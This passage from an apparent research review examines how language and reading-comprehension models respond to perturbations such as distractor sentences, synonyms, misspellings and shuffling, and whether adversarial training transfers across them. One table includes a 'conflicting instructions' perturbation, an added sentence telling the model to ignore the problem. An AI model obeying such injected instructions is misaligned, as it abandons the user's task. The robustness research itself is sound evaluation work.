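Their further claim that different perturbations are largely interchangeable goes beyond the evidence. In a statistical analysis, the kind of noise, the prompt wording, the number of worked examples and the output setting each explained no more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores. But this analysis measures only average effects. Suppose one perturbation makes a system get five questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and five others right that it had missed, while a second perturbation does the same to ten different questions. Neither changes the average score, so a tester relying on averages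 would wrongly conclude that they expose the same weakness, or none.

The tests also provide little evidence about changes to the passage. The configurations varied prompts and settings, but none added a competing sentence, reordered the text or altered its facts. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to light changes that preserve meaning. Their result is good evidence that models become more consistent on easy tasks, but it doesn't show whether a model that is robust to a reworded prompt is also robust to a distractor.

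### Models with opposite profiles

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reports a clear case in which one model resisted an intervention better than another model but did not resist all the others better. If one common factor determined robustness, it would have. The study altered 100 school mathematics problems at five levels of severity, producing several thousand versions. Its stability score is the percentage of correct answers, with more weight on versions whose text changed more. The table leaves out a seventh type of change, which makes the problem unanswerable.

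| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Inessential padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
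| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Misspellings lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only 4% relative to its accuracy on unaltered problems, but irrelevant sentences lowered it by 24% and padding by 27%. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, showed the opposite pattern. Misspellings lowered its accuracy by 35%, while irrelevant sentences and padding did not lower it at all, so no single robustness score could predict both models' results.

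Each model was weak where the other was strong, and their difference in clean accuracy cannot explain this. The form of their answers cannot explain it either, since both models wrote out their steps. The gaps also look too large for chance, with at least 600 tests for each type of change involved. However, the study used only 100 original problems, all from one kind of task. A mathematics problem is also much shorter than most passages, and nearly every number in it may matter.

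The same table supports a weaker version of the common-factor view. Conflicting instructions, such as an added sentence telling the model to ignore the problem, lowered every model's score, but the two strongest models withstood all the other changes in the table. Differences in which changes hurt a model may therefore be easiest to find among models that are neither very weak nor close to perfect.

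Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, found that substitution and reordering had different effects on language models. They tested four GPT-2 models and two newer Qwen2.5 models on 300 Wikipedia extracts. They measured how well each model predicted the next token using negative log-likelihood, which rises when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens that actually follow.

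Replacing 30% of the tokens at random raised the measure by 0.86 less for the GPT-2 models than for the Qwen models, on average. Shuffling the tokens in a window covering 30% of the text raised it by 0.30 more for GPT-2. The older GPT-2 models were relatively more robust to random substitution but less robust to shuffling. When the replacements were synonyms, the gap between the two groups was only 0.04.

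This is the most direct comparison of substitution and reordering among these studies, but it does not involve questions. Chan and colleagues also give no measure of uncertainty for these differences. The two families split text into tokens differently, so their scores are not fully comparable.

Even for a single model, the change with the largest effect can depend on how the effect is measured. When Chan and colleagues altered 30% of the text for the smallest GPT-2 model, random characters changed its written output the most, while random tokens did the most damage to its predictions.

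The contrast is less certain for changes to questions and answer options. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Typing errors in the questions lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 10.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Gemma-2-2B was among the models most resistant to such errors on the harder MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy rose slightly. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell by about 12% when "All of the above" replaced a wrong option, and by 9.7% when options such as "Both A and B" were added. The Phi models improved slightly when these combined options were added.

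The results come from different datasets, so the contrast may partly reflect differences in the questions. Gemma-2-2B also probably scored near chance on GPQA because it is so small. A model near chance may appear robust or fragile by luck, which is another reason to compare models with similar clean accuracy.

### Failures on the same questions

Scores for whole models cannot show whether two interventions affect the same questions. If a system answers 1,000 questions correctly on the original passages, then fails 10% of them under word substitution and 20% with distractors, the 100 questions it fails under substitution could all be among the 200 it fails with distractors, or none of them could be. To find out, a tester needs the result for each question under both interventions.

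| | Fails with distractor | Correct with distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with substitution | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct with substitution | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the failures were independent, the share of questions failing under both interventions would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The table shows 8%, four times as many. The correlation between the two kinds of failure compares the observed overlap with the expected one:

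correlation = (0.08 − 0.1 × 0.2) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5

A correlation of 0.5 is high in this case because the maximum possible was 0.67. Substitution caused only 100 failures, so no more than 100 questions could fail under both interventions. Testing with distractors alone would find 80 of the 100 questions that fail under substitution, while testing with substitution alone would find only 80 of the 200 that fail with distractors.

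Even this overlap can arise without a shared weakness. Suppose 250 of the questions are hard for the system and the other 750 are so easy that it never fails them. On the hard questions, the system fails 40% of the time under substitution and 80% of the time with distractors, and the two kinds of failure are independent, so their correlation within this group is zero. The expected results are 100 failures under substitution, 200 with distractors and 80 under both, as in the table.

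"Hard" here may only mean that the system was already unsure of its answer. The medical distractors of Hong and colleagues changed such answers most often, and many other interventions would probably affect them too. A tester should therefore measure the system's confidence on the original passages, or its success rate over repeated attempts, then group questions with similar values and calculate the overlap within each group. If an overlap remains, a shared weakness is more likely.

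Features of the question and text are a poor substitute for such measurements. Wu, Arendt and Volkova trained a program to predict BERT's errors on altered passages from features such as question type, answer length and the readability of the text, but it did little or no better than always choosing the more common outcome. For replaced words, its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for that baseline. For paraphrases, both scores were 0.82.

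Few studies directly measure this overlap. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found a correlation of 0.37 for GPT-5.4, but only across different kinds of irrelevant text. The correlation between a distractor's effect and a synonym's could well be lower, because these interventions have less in common.

### A design that could settle the question

A *crossed design* applies every intervention to the same questions and gives every version to the same systems. AdvRACE does this with its four test sets, but it has only four models and includes no sound test of reordering or paraphrased passages. A fuller experiment could start with 1,000 questions and twelve versions of each:

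- the original passage
- two different word substitutions
- two different distractors
- two different sentence orders
- two paraphrases that keep the answer
- two edits that change it
- one combination of a word substitution and a distractor

Two distractors will not make a system fail on exactly the same questions, even if they test the same ability, so the correlation between their effects provides a baseline for comparing distractors with substitutions. If that baseline is 0.6, a correlation of 0.55 between distractors and substitutions would suggest nearly the same weakness, while 0.1 would suggest two different ones. Combining a distractor with a substitution would also catch word-matching systems that survive either change alone.

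People would have to check every version of each question, and the main comparison should include only questions whose versions all pass. Otherwise, one intervention might look more harmful because its remaining questions were harder. Questions that depend on sentence order should form a separate group, because shuffling the sentences can change their answers.

Matching the strength of the interventions is harder, because no natural unit measures them all. Swapping two paragraphs moves many words without changing any, while inserting "almost" adds one word and can reverse a fact. One solution is to prepare each answer-preserving intervention at several strengths and compare the versions that lower human readers' accuracy by the same amount, for example two percentage points. Edits that change the answer need a separate comparison, because the system should then change its answer instead of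 keeping it.

A fair comparison also requires that either no intervention involves a search for changes that disrupt the model, or each gets the same number of attempts against every system. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at the same positions with either random tokens or tokens that a search had selected to disrupt the model. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with up to 30% of the tokens replaced, the negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 to 8.52 with random tokens and to 11.03 with selected ones.

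Testing about 30 independent systems would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between robustness to two interventions. Several sizes of one model share much of their training, so they would count for less than the same number of unrelated models. The tester could hold clean accuracy roughly constant by choosing systems that score within a narrow range, such as 78% to 82%, or by training different encoder-only models until each reached 80%. Keeping only the questions that every system answers correctly would be simpler, but it would remove most of the difficult cases.

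The analysis would then test whether, among systems with similar clean accuracy, those that lose the least accuracy under substitution also lose the least with distractors and reordering. It would separately test whether each system fails on the same questions under each intervention, after accounting for the system's original confidence.

If 30 systems answered each version of each question five times, they would produce 1.8 million answers, about 14 times as many as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected. Having people check the altered passages would probably be a greater obstacle than collecting the answers, since the 1,000 questions would require 11,000 such passages.

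## Does training against one intervention protect against others?

Training is a stronger test of a shared cause than correlation, because researchers can train a model on one intervention and measure the effect on others. In AdvRACE, the models that lost the most accuracy from inserted sentences also lost the most from character swaps, with a correlation of 0.99. This may be because better models resist both attacks. But *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* reports that training one of those models, RoBERTa, on either kind of change did not protect it against the other. Training on inserted sentences lowered its accuracy on character swaps from 69.4% to 67.5%, and training on character swaps lowered its accuracy on inserted sentences from 62.3% to 57.8%.

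### What a model can learn from a repair

Suppose a developer trains a system on thousands of passages that end with a sentence like "The Barlow bridge was designed by Leo Marsh in 1911." The system might learn to check which bridge the question is about, or it might learn to ignore the last sentence or never to answer "Leo Marsh". Any of these would give a perfect score on new passages with the same kind of ending. But a system that ignores the last sentence will fail when the tester moves the distractor to the front, and a system that avoids "Leo Marsh" will fail when the fake designer is Mia Stone.

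If training against one intervention doesn't protect a model against another, that is only weak evidence that the two weaknesses have different causes, because the model may have learned something too narrow to address either cause. Protection that does carry over is better evidence of a shared cause, but the extra training may instead have improved the model in general or made it more willing to answer when a passage looks strange.

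### Distractors in a fixed place

Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on ordinary SQuAD passages together with copies that ended in a distractor. To save money, they left out the AddSent step in which crowdworkers correct the distractor sentences. The training raised F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, while the score on unmodified passages fell only from 75.8 to 75.1. It helped much less on a variant that put the distractor at the start of the passage and used new fake answers, where F1 rose only from 34.3 to 39.2.

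Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the effects of the position and the fake answers. They used a stronger version of BiDAF and wrote a new procedure, AddSentDiverse, which puts the distractor at a random place. It also draws each fake answer from the real answers in the SQuAD training data, matching the type, so no particular name signals a distractor. Altered examples made up 20% of the training data. These are the F1 scores:

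| Training data | Unmodified | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor at random | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the main shortcut. A model trained with distractors at the front scored 79.8 when they were there and 60.2 when they came last.

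A tester who used only AddSent would have chosen the wrong training method. The model that had learned the shortcut scored 79.6 on that test, slightly higher than the model trained on varied distractors, because the shortcut works well there.

Varying the examples still left errors, and Wang and Bansal suspected that word embeddings, which place opposites close together, made it hard for the model to tell an altered question from the original. They added a signal that marks whether a word in the passage has a synonym or antonym in the question, and vice versa. Without distractors in training, the signal raised the AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6, apparently because ordinary SQuAD questions do little to teach a model to use it. With distractors, it raised the score from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered a point on unmodified passages. In about a third of the remaining AddSent errors, the model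 took its answer from the distractor. Most of the others were on questions it had also got wrong without a distractor.

All of these test distractors come from the same sentence-building rules, so the experiment shows that a repair can still work when the distractors have a new position and new names, but not that it protects against a different kind of intervention.

### Training on each of four attacks

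The AdvRACE experiment compares different kinds of intervention. For each of four attacks, the researchers altered a quarter of the RACE training data, added the altered examples to the original data and trained RoBERTa on both. They also trained one model with the altered examples from all four attacks. The table shows accuracy on each test set.

| Added to the training data | Original test | Inserted sentences | Character swaps | Extracted options | Generated options |
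|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| Inserted sentences | 82.1 | **88.0** | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| Character swaps | 81.5 | 57.8 | **74.1** | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Extracted options | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | **89.4** | 73.3 |
| Generated options | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | **86.5** |
| All four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Bold scores are for tests on the same attack used in training. When the test attack was different, accuracy fell in eight combinations and rose in four. All four gains came from training with new wrong options. Training with extracted options gave some protection against generated ones, and vice versa, and both kinds of training helped against inserted sentences.

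Some of the bold scores are suspiciously high. After training on inserted sentences, RoBERTa scored higher on passages with two misleading sentences (88.0%) than on the original passages (82.1%). A model that had only learned to ignore these sentences should have scored about the same on both. The researchers therefore built a diagnostic test in which the inserted text combined the question with the *correct* answer. This made the questions very easy for ordinary RoBERTa, which scored 95.8%. The model trained on inserted sentences scored 19.7%, and the model trained on all four attacks scored 11.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so both models had learned to avoid whatever option the inserted text contained.

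The new wrong options were also often recognizable without the passage or the question. When the researchers trained and tested RoBERTa on only the four options, it picked the right one 39.8% of the time with the original options, 73.8% with extracted ones and 83.7% with generated ones. In the altered sets, a person wrote the correct option and a program produced the other three, so a model can often find the answer by looking for the one written by a person. That would explain why training on either set helped with the other.

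It would not explain the rise from 62.3% to 76.2% on inserted sentences, because people wrote all the options in that test. The researchers suggest that extracted options make the model rely less on matching text. A cruder rule, rejecting any option that the passage contains verbatim, would explain the rise equally well. The model could learn this rule because extracted options are phrases from the passage, while correct RACE answers generally do not appear there word for word. The rule would also work on inserted sentences, which end with a wrong option copied verbatim. If this is right, the model trained on extracted options would also fail the diagnostic test, which the researchers ran only on the other two retrained models.

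### Training a model to be unsure

Shinoda and colleagues tried a repair in the opposite direction. They wanted models to *lose* confidence when an alteration removes something that a reader needs. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD 1.1 with this quantity to minimise:

loss = L − λ × H

L is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer on an intact passage. H is the average entropy of the model's predictions on altered inputs, and λ sets how much H counts. Because of the minus sign, training raises the entropy. The maximum entropy of 11.9 is 2 × ln 384, because the model chooses both a start point and an end point from 384 positions.

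Each model was trained with a penalty term for one of four alterations or with the sum of all four terms. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over three training runs. A low score on the altered inputs means that the penalty worked.

| Penalised in training | Intact | Function words deleted | Question deleted | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.2 | 61.0 | 11.3 | 29.3 | 87.3 |
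| Function words deleted | 91.4 | **14.5** | 11.0 | 19.2 | 87.4 |
| Question deleted | 91.2 | 60.9 | **7.0** | 28.9 | 87.5 |
| Words shuffled | 91.2 | 47.8 | 11.2 | **12.1** | 86.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 91.3 | 59.9 | 10.2 | 10.0 | **17.0** |
| All four | 91.3 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 34.8 |

The penalty left performance on intact passages unchanged and worked on the alteration used in training. Its effect on other alterations varied. Training on deleted questions had almost no effect on the others, while training on deleted function words had a moderate effect on shuffled words, and vice versa.

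Training on shuffled sentences carried over to shuffled words, but not the reverse. RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences fell from 29.3 to 10.0 on shuffled words, with its entropy at the maximum. After training on shuffled words, it still scored 86.8 on shuffled sentences. This is probably because scrambling words also breaks the connections between neighbouring sentences, and a model must detect those breaks to recognise shuffled sentences. Shuffling whole sentences leaves each one intact, so a model that has learned to detect only scrambled words would miss the change. A correlation could not show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

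Training on shuffled sentences had no such effect on inputs with deleted function words. F1 barely changed, from 61.0 to 59.9, and the model became slightly more confident, with entropy falling from 3.17 to 2.27.

Even the penalty aimed at shuffled sentences barely changed BERT's results on them. Its F1 stayed at 83.9 and its entropy rose only from 1.43 to 1.48. Shinoda and colleagues had chosen the λ that gave the best scores on SQuAD, which in this case was the smallest they tried, 0.01. They also found that BERT's scores on intact and shuffled passages rose and fell together, as though it could not distinguish the two. They suspect that a difference in pretraining explains this, since BERT was trained to judge whether one piece of text follows another and RoBERTa was not.

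A model can also have high entropy and still rank the right answer first. After training on all four alterations, RoBERTa's entropy on shuffled sentences rounded to the maximum, but its top choice still earned an F1 of 34.8. The probabilities were nearly equal, but the right answer's was often very slightly higher than the rest.

These models did no better on unfamiliar datasets or on distractors, as the researchers had hoped they would. After training on all four alterations, RoBERTa's score under AddSent went from 62.6 to 61.9, and BERT's from 50.8 to 50.7. On Natural Questions, RoBERTa fell from 61.8 to 25.3, and to 17.5 when the penalty covered only shuffled sentences. On SearchQA, it fell from 30.7 to 14.4 with the penalty for all four alterations. Scores on HotpotQA and NewsQA hardly changed.

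Shinoda and colleagues think the altered inputs are too unlike natural text to teach anything useful about it. Shuffling also leaves individual sentences intact, and most SQuAD questions need only one, so training often penalizes a model for giving an answer that the passage supports. A model trained this way could well become less confident on ordinary passages that are less smoothly connected than SQuAD's, though this would not explain why performance on HotpotQA did not suffer.

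### From distractors to synonyms

The most direct evidence on distractors and word substitution comes from *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (Maharana and Bansal, 2020). Maharana and Bansal trained RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 with an AddSentDiverse version of every example, then tested it on changes absent from the training data.

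| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after distractor training |
|---|---|---|
| Two distractors | 45.3 | 76.5 |
| Synonyms in the answer sentence | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| Question reworded | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Answer sentence removed, distractor added | 77.8 | 70.9 |

The gain with two distractors is large but unsurprising. The gain with synonyms is more interesting because that test adds no sentences. Before distractor training, the model scored 81.2 on unmodified passages and 9.2 points lower with synonyms. The training recovered 5.3 of those points. One explanation is that relying on words shared by the question and the passage lowers scores on both tests. Training on many misleading sentences full of the question's words may teach a model to use other evidence, which would also help when the right sentence no longer repeats those words.

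If so, rewording the question should also have become less harmful, but the gain there was only 1.6 points. A larger gain was possible, since a model whose training included reworded questions reached 60.9.

The other results suggest that distractor training may instead have made the model more willing to answer. SQuAD 2.0 lets a model reply that a question has no answer, and an ordinary model may take odd wording as a sign that the answer is missing. In the researchers' example of synonym replacement, "The UK refused to sign the Social Charter" becomes "The UK repudiated to signature the Social Charter". A model more willing to answer despite such wording would gain on the synonym test and lose where the answer sentence was missing and "no answer" was correct, which is what happened. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would help test this explanation, as would a control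 model given the same amount of extra training on unaltered passages.

Maharana and Bansal also trained a model on a mixture of six changes in equal shares. The changes included adding distractors that repeat the correct answer, removing the answer sentence, substituting synonyms and rewording questions. Scores rose on all six tests, but the score on unmodified passages fell from 81.2 to 78.8. On the synonym test, the model scored 76.4, no better than after training on distractors alone, even though the mixture included synonyms. It also scored 79.4 with two distractors but 68.0 with one, which is hard to explain by better reading.

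To avoid the loss on unmodified passages, they used a program to search for better proportions. It picks a probability for each change or combination of changes, trains a model on the resulting mixture, measures F1 on a small sample from the target dataset and uses the result to pick the next probabilities. They compared reinforcement learning with a Bayesian search, which uses earlier trials to estimate which settings are worth trying. The Bayesian search required less computation and needed only 100 rounds. The models below were trained on SQuAD 2.0, with a separate search for each target dataset. The scores are F1 on test questions that the search did not use.

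| Training mixture | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered passages | 80.6 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Equal shares | 78.4 | 46.3 | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 46.8 | 37.9 |
| Bayesian search | 80.9 | 49.0 | 41.0 |

Training on altered passages can therefore help with unfamiliar datasets, although the entropy penalty might suggest otherwise. The search had some advantage because it used questions from the target dataset to choose the proportions, but the researchers also used those questions to choose which saved version of the model trained without altered passages to test. Equal proportions, set without a search, still raised scores by between one and two points on NewsQA and TriviaQA.

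### From artificial changes to real edits

Wu and colleagues, who tested models on real Wikipedia edits, also tried to repair the failures. They searched the edit histories of the articles in the SQuAD training data and found about 5,300 edited passages for each version of the dataset. They added these passages to the training data and retrained six encoder-only models. The table gives F1 on the challenge set from SQuAD 1.1.

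| Model | Original passages, before | After | Edited passages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 67.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 | 86.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 | 90.9 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 | 91.8 | 78.5 | 81.5 |

Four models improved on the edited passages, while BERT-large and RoBERTa-large got worse. BERT-large's relative drop still shrank slightly, from 16.1% to 15.8%, because its score on the original passages fell even more. On the challenge set from SQuAD 2.0, all six models improved by 1.5 to 4.5 points on the edited passages.

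Wu and colleagues then retrained the models on artificial changes instead. Five of the thirteen kinds altered characters, for example by imitating scanning errors. The other eight altered words by replacing them with synonyms, deleting them, splitting them or swapping neighbours. Each change affected 30% of the text. This training also helped the models with natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. DistilBERT, the weakest model, benefited most. The researchers point out that an earlier study of machine translation found no such benefit from artificial changes.

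Regression to the mean weakens this evidence of transfer, which otherwise looks good because the training changes are crude and Wikipedia edits are varied. The researchers chose the challenge questions partly from the failures of these six models, so a retrained copy would tend to score lower on the original passages and higher on the edited ones even if it learned nothing from the added data. DistilBERT, SpanBERT-large and DeBERTa-large show this pattern in the table. A fair comparison would retrain each model on ordinary data with a different random seed and subtract the resulting change.

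Comparing artificial with natural training is fairer, since both produce new copies. But there are thirteen artificial methods and only one natural one, so the best artificial result has a good chance of beating the natural one by luck.

### Training language models to ignore irrelevant text

For large language models, the training method can matter as much as the examples. Lee and colleagues built a training set, NoisyInstruct, in which a question may come with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither. They used it for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, and for *reinforcement learning*, in which it writes its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. In one version of reinforcement learning, the model also earned a reward for reasoning that picked out the helpful information in the prompt.

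The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on two of the retrieval and reading datasets. Hard negatives are texts written to resemble the question. "Prompting" means the researchers changed the instructions without training the model.

| Method | MuSiQue: random document | Hard negative | SealQA: random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 17.5 | 40.3 | 33.1 |
| Prompting | 61.9 | 22.0 | 42.1 | 30.0 |
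| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.7 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 13.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 58.6 | 22.4 | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Reward for answers and reasoning | 63.2 | 20.5 | 37.6 | 36.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning roughly halved three of the four scores. The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training erases older abilities. The reward for reasoning avoided such damage, but it raised scores on these reading tasks by at most 3.6 points and lowered one. On MuSiQue with hard negatives, changing the instructions worked slightly better than this reward. Lee and colleagues report larger improvements, but mainly in averages that also cover mathematics, tool use and alignment.

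NoisyInstruct contains the same three kinds of distractor as the test (random documents, random chats and hard negatives), although the texts are different. The researchers wrote the hard negatives for both by the same procedure. The results therefore show how well a model can learn to resist the kinds of irrelevant text it saw in training, but not whether this would help it with a synonym, a new sentence order or an edited fact.

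### What separates the repairs that carry over

Variety in the training examples is the best-supported factor in whether protection extends to other interventions. Wang and Bansal compared models whose training differed only in where the distractor was placed. Random placement raised the score on distractors at the front from 52.0 to 77.4. But variety can remove only the shortcuts that a researcher has thought of. The AdvRACE sentences appeared at random places with varied names, and RoBERTa still learned to avoid the answer option they contained.

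Training against one kind of intervention seems to protect against another when the same rule gives the desired response to both. Rejecting options that appear verbatim in the passage works for both extracted options and inserted sentences, and looking for broken connections works for both shuffled sentences and shuffled words. When the tests call for different responses, the training can backfire, as distractor training did when the answer sentence was removed. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after the results were known, and none of these studies was designed to test it.

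The shared rule may have little to do with reading, so improvement on one intervention after training on another does not by itself establish a common weakness. The evidence for a common weakness is strongest between word substitution and distractors, where studies have found gains in both directions. Maharana and Bansal's models improved on synonyms after training on distractors, and Welbl and colleagues' models improved on distractors after training on altered questions. Welbl and colleagues' models also became more likely to give no answer, but this is a poor explanation for their gain because it should not raise scores on AddSent. Both results would make sense if the models had learned to check whether the details of the question match the passage. However, these are only two studies, both of encoder-only models, and neither trained models on passages with substituted words and then tested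 them on distractors.

The evidence on reordering is thinner. The entropy penalty made models less confident on shuffled passages and did not protect them against distractors, but it never rewarded them for using sentence order to find an answer. A better training set would use pairs like the two versions of the two-bridge passage, which a model can learn to answer only by following the sentence order. The tester could then check whether the model also got better at telling Harlow from Barlow.
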